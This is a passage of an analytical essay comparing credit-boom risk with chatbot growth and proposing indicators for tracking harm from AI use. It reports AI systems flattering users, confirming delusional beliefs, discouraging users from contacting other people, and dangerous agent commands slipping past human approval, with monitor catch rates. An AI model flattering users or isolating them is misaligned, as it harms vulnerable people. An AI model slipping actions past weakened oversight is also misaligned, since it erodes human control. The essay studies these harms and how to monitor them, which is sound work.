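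The average for all users can hide this shift while a product is growing. Suppose that new and experienced users each account for half of all sessions, and that new users use automatic approval in 20% of their sessions and experienced users in 40%. The overall rate is 30%. If sessions by new users triple, the overall rate falls to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. Once the new users behave like experienced ones, it rises to 40%. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so this effect could have been large.

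People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among companies and developers building their own products on Claude, a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

By August 2026, manual approval in Claude Code had become mostly a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they seem to pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones.

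Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap between the testers and auto mode.

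Work that nobody reads is not always more dangerous. The testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated check, so replacing their approval with the check would improve safety even if agents took several times as many actions. Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands.

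Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. It checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, such as deleting a database or publishing private code. It isn't designed to detect a harmless-looking edit that calculates a tax rate incorrectly. Developers still need tests and code review to catch such errors. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, so they have more code to check.

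## Where the comparison with credit holds and where it fails

The soundest part of the comparison between credit and AI is the delay between growth and harm. Other parts are weaker, and some fail.

### Delay, new users and competition

The delay is clearest in reports of delusions and dependence. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm that chatbot users, or people close to them, had sent to a support group. Where the accounts gave a duration, the median was 12 months of chatbot use and 4 months of symptoms. The two medians come from different subsets of the accounts, but they suggest that many of these people had used a chatbot for months before anything seemed wrong. People who contact such a group are not typical users. The comparison with credit holds for problems that build up slowly,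 but it fails when the harm is immediate, as when someone sends a partner a message that Claude wrote and regrets it at once.

Lenders can spot even slow problems more easily than chatbot companies can, because a loan contract sets payment dates, while a chatbot company has no set dates for checking on users. Reports of harm add further delay. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that incident databases typically record when somebody reported an incident, which can be days to months after it happened.

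Rapid growth in new users can also lower the overall rate of problems that take time to develop, as new borrowers do at a bank. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about half between late 2025 and late 2026. If a problem took a year of use to develop, at most about two thirds of today's users could have it, so the rate among all users would be at least a third lower than among long-standing ones. This part of the comparison holds for rates per user when growth comes from new people, but not when existing users send more messages, which accounts for most of the growth in ChatGPT's non-work use.

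The claim that new users are riskier than earlier ones is much less secure. A bank that wants to lend more has to accept weaker applicants, because it has already taken the safest. A chatbot company doesn't rank its users, so the next hundred million could be more or less vulnerable than the last. The trend in age may be favourable, because adults under 25 send a smaller share of ChatGPT messages than they did in 2024, and younger people seem to be at greater risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Younger participants reported more harm and more reliance on AI, although they didn't use it more often.

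Competition probably rewards looser limits in both industries. Subprime lenders rejected fewer applicants where new rivals had arrived. OpenAI's "Code Orange" in October 2025 looks like a response to similar pressure, since it followed complaints that the safer model was cold. But this is one episode at one company, and no study seems to have measured whether chatbot companies loosen their limits when competitors enter. Some customers may also push for tighter limits, since a bank, for example, has good reason to want a cautious chatbot on its website.

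### Records, losses and repairs

The difference that most weakens the comparison is that lenders record defaults, while most harm from chatbots leaves no record to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependence rarely produce a distinct event to report. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched a public database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, yet they estimate that American users had millions of such conversations each year. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury, but the gap is far too large for the database to serve as a substitute for a default rate. Vintage curves and default models need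 recorded outcomes, so analysts cannot simply apply them to chatbots.

Lenders also bear part of the losses from bad loans, while users bear most of the harm from a chatbot. Of Morrin and colleagues' reports, 57% described social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. These harms cost the AI company money only if someone sues or bad publicity drives customers away. How much companies lose is unclear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, but the filings don't show what each incident cost. Insurers could pass some of the cost back to companies through higher premiums, but according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of the risk from AI agents is currently unpriced and falls under policies that insurers wrote for other purposes.

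This difference strengthens the worry about AI. A chatbot company resembles a mortgage lender that sells every loan it makes and so has the least reason of any lender to check its borrowers.

Subprime lenders also screened more strictly, rejecting half of their applicants even in the boom, whereas chatbot companies accept almost anyone who signs up. These companies set age limits and ban some accounts, but they mostly control risk by limiting what the model will do in each conversation. The nearest equivalent of a lending standard is therefore such a limit, for example a rule against romantic role-play with teenagers. Refusal rates are a poor measure of these limits. When Meta cut unnecessary refusals, its chatbot became more useful but not necessarily less safe.

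The last difference, which mostly favours AI, is that a model update can improve every conversation from the next day on, while a bad loan made in 2006 keeps its terms until the borrower repays, refinances or defaults. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that about 40% of ChatGPT's answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm were acceptable until July 2025, 80% in August and September, and 92% from October.

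An update can do harm just as fast, as HH did in April 2025. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could affect many products at once. An update also cannot reverse what has already happened to a user who has quit her job or come to believe in a conspiracy. For an analyst, the date of a conversation may therefore matter more than the date the user joined. Analysts who follow cohorts of users should also record which model the users were talking to.

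### Why use grows

Keeton's distinction between kinds of loan growth carries over better than most of the comparison, though with one important change.

| Why use grows | Limits and flattery | Harm per conversation | Likely order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company loosens limits or the model flatters more (supply) | Looser limits or more flattery | Higher | New version, growth, harm |
| More people want help (demand) | No change | Depends on who comes | Growth, harm |
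| The product gets better (productivity) | No change needed | Lower for a given use | New version, growth, fewer failures |

A chatbot company rarely chooses its users the way a bank chooses its borrowers, so the change is in demand. If a recession sends many anxious people to ChatGPT, the average conversation becomes riskier even though OpenAI has changed nothing.

Growth from a better product need not lower quality. If a model makes fewer mistakes about medicines and more people ask about them as a result, each of those questions carries less risk. Average harm across all conversations can still rise if questions about medicines are riskier than most and become a larger share of use. Growth from looser limits or more flattering answers is more worrying because the change that attracts people also makes their conversations worse.

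Usage totals look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an analyst would need the date of every change to the model and its limits, and each version's scores on a fixed set of test conversations for accuracy, flattery and willingness to help with risky requests. She would also need usage growth around those dates, broken down by type of use, and evidence of harm from a random sample of users some months later. If accuracy improves, flattery stays level, and use grows most in programming, where people can check the answers, a better product is the likely cause. If flattery rises sharply and personal advice grows most in the following weeks, the model has probably become more agreeable to users in a way that harms them.

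In practice, one update often changes accuracy and flattery together. The clearest evidence would come from randomly assigning users to versions that differ in only one respect and following them for months instead of the usual week. Existing chat logs can't replace such an experiment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from people who reported psychological harm, and found that conversations were twice as long when the chatbot used certain tactics. The tactics may have kept people talking, but a longer conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to use them.

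### People who have no other help

A bank usually avoids a loss by rejecting a risky applicant, but a chatbot that turns away someone in distress may leave that person with nobody to talk to. If more people in distress use chatbots, harm-weighted quality will probably fall, because the measure ignores benefits. Yet those people may be better off than they would have been alone, and a company that drove them away to improve its average would do them a disservice.

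Many people are in this position at least some of the time. In a survey of 584 AI users in Israel, 47% of those who reported severe distress had turned to AI for emotional support or help with coping (בליזובסקי, 2026, *בסקר ישראלי, 47% ממשתמשי הבינה המלאכותית שדיווחו על מצוקה קשה פנו אליה*). *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI during a mental health crisis, found that 32% of survey respondents had no professional or peer available at the time. Some of them had a regular therapist, who was presumably unavailable at night.

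Varadarajan and colleagues' survey suggests that a complete lack of help is less common. Of their participants, 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15% had received no professional care in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About 30% said that professional help cost too much, and a similar share said that it wasn't available soon enough. But 16% used AI as their only support, and 70% of this group had thought about suicide in the past year. The objection therefore applies to a minority of these users, but that minority includes many of those at greatest risk.

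A net measure would deal with the objection by subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway:

net harm = Σ share of users in group × (harm with the chatbot − harm without it)

In an invented example, people with no other help have a 10% chance of getting seriously worse within a month, which a chatbot lowers to 7%. People who would otherwise have talked to a friend or a doctor have a 4% chance, which the chatbot raises to 6%.

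| Per 1,000 users in distress | 30% have no other help | 50% have no other help |
|---|---|---|
| Get worse with the chatbot | 63 | 65 |
| Would get worse without it | 58 | 70 |
| Net harm | +5 | −5 |

As the share of users with no other help rises from 30% to 50%, more users get worse, but the chatbot goes from doing net harm to doing net good. An analyst who saw only the first row would conclude that quality had fallen.

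The second row is the hard one to measure because it requires a comparison group of people in similar distress who don't use the chatbot but are free to use whatever other help they can find. Comparing chatbot users with patients of a good therapist would make the chatbot look too bad if few of its users could see one, and comparing them with people who get no help would make it look too good.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with roughly the right design. The researchers randomly assigned adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to nine conversations with ChatGPT over three weeks, a therapy app, or no intervention. Compared with the 43 people who got no intervention, the 60 in the ChatGPT group improved moderately on one depression scale, but not significantly on a second depression scale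 or on measures of anxiety and well-being. With four outcomes and no correction for multiple tests, the one positive result is weak evidence. The trial was also far too small to detect rare harm, and it supports few conclusions about people in crisis because the researchers recruited volunteers mainly through advertisements, emails and a wellness app.

The result can also depend on what the comparison group does instead. In the month-long experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), repeated emotional conversations with AI had no measurable effect on people's emotional health compared with a single conversation, while repeated conversations about politics improved it slightly. Repeated emotional conversations therefore look neutral compared with a single conversation, but slightly worse than repeated political ones.

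Using a chatbot may also change how much other help people have. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, reanalysed the 28-day trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Daily personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's stated preferences towards AI and away from other people, while conversations on other subjects did not. If people act on that preference, some will later have nobody else to turn to because they stopped contacting other people. A net measure should therefore record what help people had before they began to use the chatbot. Recording this only at the time of a crisis would overstate the chatbot's benefit to people who had lost other help through using it.

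It should also report results by level of risk. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits as other participants, but more reliance on AI and more harmful behaviour by the AI, such as discouraging them from talking to other people. An overall average could show a net benefit even if the people at highest risk were worse off.

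Denying suicidal people a chatbot for a trial would be hard to justify. A company could instead introduce a new safeguard at random times in different regions, though this would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of the chatbot. Another option is a difference-in-differences design like the one in the Cursor study. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used one to follow social media users for a year before and after some of them took up an AI companion. But people often turn to a chatbot because their lives have just got worse, so they might have fared differently from the comparison group even without it.

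### Tests on AI data

The central claim of the comparison is that looser limits or a shift towards riskier use predicts more harm later. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI data. Two studies have compared how fast harm and use grew, and both found that use grew faster.

Trout and colleagues built an incident index from incident reports, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures, and a usage index from users, messages, computing and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They see the fall as consistent with safer models, but suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. OpenAI's moderation figures, which don't depend on the press, grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, almost as fast as messages to ChatGPT, which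 grew 5.8-fold. But moderation figures can overstate the growth in violations, because a company that looks harder for violations will find more of them.

Mengesha and colleagues came closer to a proper harm rate. They estimate that conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about a third. Given the uncertainty in their inputs, they estimate a 59% probability that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both grew. The remaining cases were too close to classify.

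This is evidence that the rate effect was favourable in one dangerous kind of use. It can't show a mix effect, because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users talk about suicide to every chatbot and every month of both years. This assumes that such conversations grew exactly as fast as total use. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so it is probably too high for ordinary ones.

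A real test would need data on the composition of use at one date and the amount of harm at a later date, with enough separate cases to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues studied 175 credit booms, but only a handful of large chatbot companies exist, each with a few years of history. Comparing countries, age groups or topics within one company would provide more cases, but they would not be fully independent if the same update reached all of them on the same day.

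## Indicators that track the composition of AI use

To find out whether a riskier mix of AI use leads to more harm later, someone has to record the mix regularly. Eight indicators could track it, and companies already hold most of the data. Five are proposals, because no company appears to publish them. Nobody has yet shown that any of the eight predicts harm.

| Indicator | Formula | Data needed | Status |
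|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk share | High-risk interactions ÷ all interactions | Random sample sorted by risk class | Measured for rated Claude conversations |
| High-risk share of growth | Increase in high-risk interactions ÷ increase in all interactions | High-risk share at two dates, growth in total use | Proposal |
| Average harm at fixed shares | Σ (old share of each class × its current harm rate) | Harm rate in each class | Proposal |
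| Heaviest users' share | Messages from the most active 5% of users ÷ all messages | Message counts per account | Proposal |
| Very long sessions | Sessions of more than 100 messages ÷ all sessions | Session lengths | Proposal |
| Harm by cohort | Users in a cohort with a sign of harm by a given month of use ÷ all users in the cohort | Accounts followed over time | Proposal |
| Approval gap | Thumbs-up rate of flagged conversations − average thumbs-up rate | Ratings, harm classifier | Measured for Claude |
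| Unreviewed agent work | Agents' changes that no person reviewed ÷ all agents' changes | Review records | Measured for all code changes at one company |

### The mix of use and its growth

The high-risk share should change before harm occurs, because people ask a chatbot about a divorce or a diagnosis before its advice can hurt them. OpenAI could publish a rough version without measuring anything new, because its classifier already has one label for health and self-care and another for relationships and personal reflection. But the first version of Signals merged the health label with tutoring and how-to advice, and the relationships label with greetings and role-play. The indicator also fails to capture changes in risk within a class, as in the earlier example where routine questions became a larger part of personal advice.

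In the earlier worked example, personal advice, the high-risk class, made up 65 of the 200 million added interactions, or 32.5%, compared with 25% of all use. The share of growth gives an earlier signal because the large body of existing use slows any change in the overall share. An outsider can calculate it from two published shares and the factor *g* by which total use grew:

high-risk share of growth = (g × new share − old share) ÷ (g − 1)

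This can already be calculated for non-work use of ChatGPT, although non-work use is not a risk class. If non-work messages were 53% of the total in June 2024, Deming's growth figures imply that they made up about 77% of the messages added over the next year and 73% of all messages in June 2025.

The formula becomes unreliable when growth is slow. If use grows by 5%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the new share changes the result by 2.1 points. If total use shrinks, the result means very little. Analysts should therefore calculate it over a period long enough for use to grow substantially, such as a year or more.

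Average harm at fixed shares, the standardized figure from the same example, fell from 1.45% to 1.16%. It shows whether the model is getting worse at a given mix of tasks, even when rapid growth in safe uses holds down the overall average. But the old shares go out of date, and a kind of use that did not exist in the base year has a weight of zero, however dangerous it is. Statistical offices handle the same problem in price indexes by regularly updating the basket of goods and linking the old series to the new one.

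The reverse calculation applies the old harm rates to the new shares. In the example, average harm would have been 2.60% if the model had not improved. Because the calculation needs no new data on harm, a company could do it within days of the end of each month.

### Heavy users, long sessions and cohorts

If 5% of users each send 200 more messages a week, as in the earlier example, the average rises only from 20 to 30, but the share of messages from the most active 5% could rise from 5% to 37%. Calculating this share doesn't require reading any conversations. The change could come well before any visible harm, since many of the people in Morrin and colleagues' reports had used a chatbot for months before they had symptoms.

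But the heaviest users may be translators or programmers who are doing well. Calculating the figure separately for high-risk topics would help. A company should also report how many users exceed a fixed number of messages, because an influx of occasional users changes who belongs to the top 5%.

Very long sessions may matter because false beliefs tend to build up during a conversation. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being watched or persecuted, typically over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. But long sessions may become less dangerous as models improve. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 models stayed over 95% reliable in a test of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Because some people keep all their chats in one thread, the number of messages sent without a long break would be a better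 indicator than the number of messages in a thread.

Harm by cohort groups users by when they joined and tracks the share who show a sign of harm over time, much as a vintage curve tracks defaults on loans issued in the same period. For example, 0.2% of users who joined in January might show a sign of harm within six months of joining, compared with 0.3% of those who joined in July. Comparing cohorts gives an earlier warning than the overall rate, which is lowered by new users who have had little time to show harm.

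No statistical method can fully separate the effects of join date, length of use and current date without further assumptions, because the first two always add up to the third. If a bad update comes out in December, the July cohort encounters it in its fifth month and the January cohort in its eleventh, so their curves differ even if the users are alike. Marking updates on the curves would help, because a jump in every cohort on the same date suggests that the update caused it. People who leave after a bad experience also disappear from the data unless the company surveys them.

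### Approval and review

If users give a thumbs-up to 80% of flagged conversations and 70% of all rated ones, the approval gap is +10 points. When the gap is positive, a company that uses ratings to train models or choose between them will tend to get more of the flagged behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found a positive gap for all three kinds of disempowerment potential.

Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. People who want a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may just be generous raters. A company could check by running an experiment like Cheng and colleagues' on its own users.

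The share of agent work that no person reviews should rise before defects do, since a fault that no one looked for may take months to surface. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, the share of code changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. This indicator fails when people approve work without reading it, as many users of Claude Code did. It can also make a product look worse when an automated check replaces a careless human one. The share of work that reviewers check effectively is more useful than the share they approve, and a company could estimate it by planting known faults in a small sample of changes and recording how many its reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

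### What YouTube and Meta measure

For years, video and social media companies have measured rare harms in very large volumes of use. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's violative view rate as the estimated share of views going to videos that break YouTube's rules, excluding spam. The rate is based on views because a banned video that nobody watches does little damage. Facebook (2019) gave the same reason for its measure, prevalence.

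*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains how YouTube samples views to estimate the share that go to videos violating its policies. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and YouTube divides views into five groups, four by score and one for videos without a score. It randomly samples views from each group, oversampling the riskier ones, and trained reviewers judge the videos. YouTube then weights the results by the true size of each group. Every day it adjusts the sample sizes using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. With about 4,000 sampled views a day, it estimated a violative view rate of 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

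Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judged the method statistically sound. Google paid for his review, and he did not have access to the underlying data or assess how accurately reviewers rated the videos. The margin of error covers only sampling error, so it would not widen if a reviewer consistently misjudged a type of video.

The same design would suit chatbots. Suppose 0.07% of conversations show some problem, and a classifier places 90% of these among the riskiest 1%. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations chosen at random, the margin of error is 0.052 percentage points, almost as large as the rate. If they instead read 2,000 from the riskiest 1% and 8,000 from the rest, the margin falls to 0.021 points. A simple random sample would need about 60,000 conversations to reach the same margin.

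Changes to a platform's rules can also affect these figures. Google warns that the violative view rate will rise if YouTube bans a new type of content. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling raised the rate slightly in early 2025. A company could also lower its rate by permitting more types of content.

Changes in how reviewers work can have the same effect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) showed a higher prevalence of nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and changes to the review process, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) showed that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% in late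 2025 to about 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026, but Meta attributed this rise to world events. Outsiders can't check either explanation. If reviewers rescored the same set of old samples every quarter, changes in their scores would show how much the standard had moved.

A rate also doesn't show how many views are involved. When YouTube introduced its measure, the NZ Herald reported that the rate had been between 0.63% and 0.72% in late 2017, but that YouTube would not say how many times people had watched the videos. Even with the fall to 0.18%, the number of these views would have increased if total viewing had grown more than fourfold.

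Surveys can reveal harm that a platform's rules don't cover. In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed users about their bad experiences. According to slides from Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, an existing survey focused on experiences that broke the rules, while the new one drew on all the kinds of problems users had raised. Instagram planned to repeat the new survey every six months. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition.

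Surveys depend on memory and on who answers, but a result of 19% need not contradict a prevalence of around 0.1%. If one view in 1,000 contains nudity and a teenager sees 200 posts a week, she has about an 18% chance of seeing some nudity that week. For chatbots, a survey could ask what happened after a conversation, such as whether the user regretted following the advice, which chat logs rarely record.

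### ImpactBench, a test of models

Researchers can also measure model behaviour without data on real use. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on 809 behaviours drawn from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. Some are desirable, such as encouraging a user to reflect on her own reasoning, and others are undesirable, such as claiming to understand her better than her family does.

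Each behaviour has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns and tries to make the model fail, and GPT-5.6 Luna judges whether the behaviour occurred. In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between a secure job and an offer in another city. The model first suggested ways to compare them, but when the user became impatient, it told them to turn the offer down.

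In 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desirable behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable one 53.1% of the time. Their scores varied much more for avoiding harm (29.8% to 68.4%) than for being helpful (59.2% to 75.1%). A test that measured only helpfulness would therefore miss most of the difference between models.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the scenarios are stress tests, and that failure rates do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in normal use. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of them. The researchers also tested models without the extra safeguards that a finished product may have.

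The benchmark is useful for monitoring mainly because it keeps the questions the same. If a new version scores worse with the same simulated user and the same judge, a change in who uses the product can't be the reason. The benchmark resembles average harm at fixed shares in this respect, but its weights come from the number of behaviours each source contributed, not from how people use chatbots. Two of the 26 sources supply more than half of the undesirable behaviours. When the researchers gave every source equal weight, Claude Sonnet 5 overtook Grok 4.6 at avoiding harm.

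A company could instead weight each area by its share of real use and the severity of the harm. The choice of weights would matter a lot, because the models avoided undesirable behaviour in 73% of tests about privacy and security but only 16% of tests about learning.

Small differences between versions may also come from the judge. When it scored the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. It agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases compared with theirs. All ten models failed every harm test from one source, which concerns chatbots that intrude on users' planning, and the researchers want to check those tests before attributing the failures to the models.

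### How classifier errors distort rare rates

Most of the indicators depend on a classifier, and its mistakes matter most when the problem is rare. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Together they determine what a company sees:

flagged rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

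OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table shows what happens if the classifier's specificity falls from 99.95% to 99.90%, assuming that 0.07% is the true prevalence and that the classifier's sensitivity is 90%.

| Share of all users | Specificity 99.95% | Specificity 99.90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 0.063% | 0.063% |
| Wrongly flagged | 0.050% | 0.100% |
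| Total flagged | 0.113% | 0.163% |
| Correct flags as a share of all flags | 56% | 39% |

The flagged rate rises by 44%, although no more users are ill. Specificity can fall like this even if the classifier doesn't change. If it wrongly flags one in 40,000 harmless messages, and one flag is enough to count a user, specificity per user falls from 99.95% to 99.90% when everyone goes from 20 messages a week to 40. Higher engagement alone could therefore be mistaken for a rise in mental illness.

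In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

estimated prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a flagged rate of 0.113% and the correct specificity, the correction formula gives a prevalence of 0.07%. But if specificity has fallen to 99.90% and the analyst still uses 99.95%, the estimate is 0.126%, which is 79% too high. In that case, the correction enlarges the apparent increase. The formula can also give a negative prevalence if the true specificity is higher than the analyst believes.

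Measuring specificity directly is expensive. Among 10,000 users without the problem, a classifier with 99.95% specificity would wrongly flag about 5, and one with 99.90% about 10, a difference that could easily be chance. It is much cheaper to check the flags themselves and use

estimated prevalence = flagged rate × share of flags that are correct ÷ sensitivity

By reviewing 500 flagged users, the company could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 56% from 39%. It would still need to sample unflagged users occasionally, because sensitivity can change too.

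Published tests of chatbot classifiers are much smaller than this. Sharma and colleagues compared theirs with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. The classifier and the rater gave the same grade in 74% of the 350 comparisons. They deliberately included many severe cases. This helps test the grades, but such a sample can't be used to estimate how often the classifier wrongly flags an ordinary conversation. The smaller model used for initial screening also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have graded moderate or severe. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough true cases, and warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

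### Disclosure, gaming and privacy

Even a perfect classifier can detect distress only when users write about it. Suppose 1,000 users are in distress, and the share who tell the chatbot about it rises from 30% to 45%. The classifier would count 450 cases instead of 300, although the number of users in distress has not changed. Sharma and colleagues could not rule out that this kind of change explained the rise they found. To check for it, a company could ask a random panel of users to fill in a standard questionnaire about distress every few months. If the chat figures rose and the questionnaire scores did not, users had probably become more open about their distress. The share of bad answers among conversations about distress is also less sensitive to disclosure than the number of such conversations.

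If managers or regulators set targets for these indicators, staff will have reasons to improve the numbers without improving the product. A company could reduce very long sessions by automatically starting a new chat after 100 messages. It could lower its share of high-risk use by refusing to discuss health, which would hurt people who have no one else to ask. Engineers could cut the recorded amount of unreviewed work to zero by clicking "approve" on everything without reading it.

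Using several indicators makes them harder to game, because most tricks improve one figure and leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Starting new chats automatically, for example, would not change the heaviest users' share of use. Definitions should stay fixed for a set period. When a company replaces a classifier, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a few months and publish both results.

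Privacy limits what companies can measure and release. Reviewers can watch a public YouTube video, but a user's conversation with an AI system about their marriage is private. One solution is to pay a panel of users who agree to let researchers read their chats, though these users may not be typical.

The noise that OpenAI adds to Signals protects individual messages, not people. To protect a person who may have sent 500 messages of the same kind, the noise would have to be up to 500 times larger. A company could limit how many messages each person contributes to the statistics, but that would remove the people whom the heaviest users' share is meant to detect. A count of users is much easier to protect because each person adds at most one to it. OpenAI could therefore publish the share of users who send more than 500 messages a week with very little noise.

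### How to back-test the indicators

A back-test asks whether an indicator would have given a useful warning in the past. The analyst first fixes the definitions and then calculates each indicator using only the data available at each date. The measure of later harm should come from a different source, such as a survey, because a faulty classifier could otherwise move both the indicator and the outcome. For a set of countries or age groups, the test could take this form:

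harm six months later = a × indicator + b × growth in use + c × current harm + group effect + month effect

The month effect removes changes that affect every group at once, such as the release of a new model. The regression must also include current harm because the mix of use changes slowly. A group with a lot of risky use today will probably have a lot in six months, so the high-risk share would seem to predict harm even if it gave no early warning. The coefficient *a* shows whether the indicator helps predict harm beyond what current harm and growth in use already predict, much as Greenwood and Hanson tested whether issuer quality had predictive power beyond the growth of debt.

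Analysts could also test the indicators against known episodes. If the approval gap is a useful indicator, it should have been unusually wide in the A/B test of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. A good set of indicators should also have improved after August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. But there are only a few such episodes, and analysts already know how they turned out. Publishing forecasts now and checking them in a year would be a stronger test.

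False alarms would be common without strict thresholds. If each of the eight indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month and they are independent, at least one will go off in about a third of months. Requiring the same indicator to go off two months in a row would cut this to about 2%. In practice the reduction would be smaller, since an indicator that is high by chance in one month often stays high in the next. The rule also delays a true warning by a month.

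Companies delete old conversations, so a company that wants to run a back-test in 2028 should start saving monthly totals now for each class, user group and model version. It can keep these totals after it deletes the conversations. It should also keep a small sample of conversations from consenting users so that it can apply future classifiers to old data.

### What companies publish and what laws require

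No major chatbot company appears to regularly publish a harm rate, as YouTube and Meta do. OpenAI updates its figures on what people use ChatGPT for, but appears not to have updated its estimates of how many users are in distress. Anthropic's researchers have released the instructions for their classifiers, so other companies could apply the same definitions to their own products.

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS), found that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting. Sixteen American states passed laws on chatbots in the first seven months of 2026. The commission recommends that Virginia require companies to disclose more, partly because secrecy slowed the response to harm from social media.

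California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The law limits the report to listed items, which do not include the number of users or conversations, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate a referral rate. If referrals rise from 1 million to 1.5 million while the number of users also grows by half, the official figures will show the increase in referrals but not that the rate per user stayed the same.

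Even a rate of referrals would be hard to interpret, because a chatbot that detects more suicidal users will make more referrals, while one that misses them all will report zero and look the safest. To tell these cases apart, the state would also need each company's user count and an estimate, from a random sample of conversations, of how many people in danger received no referral.
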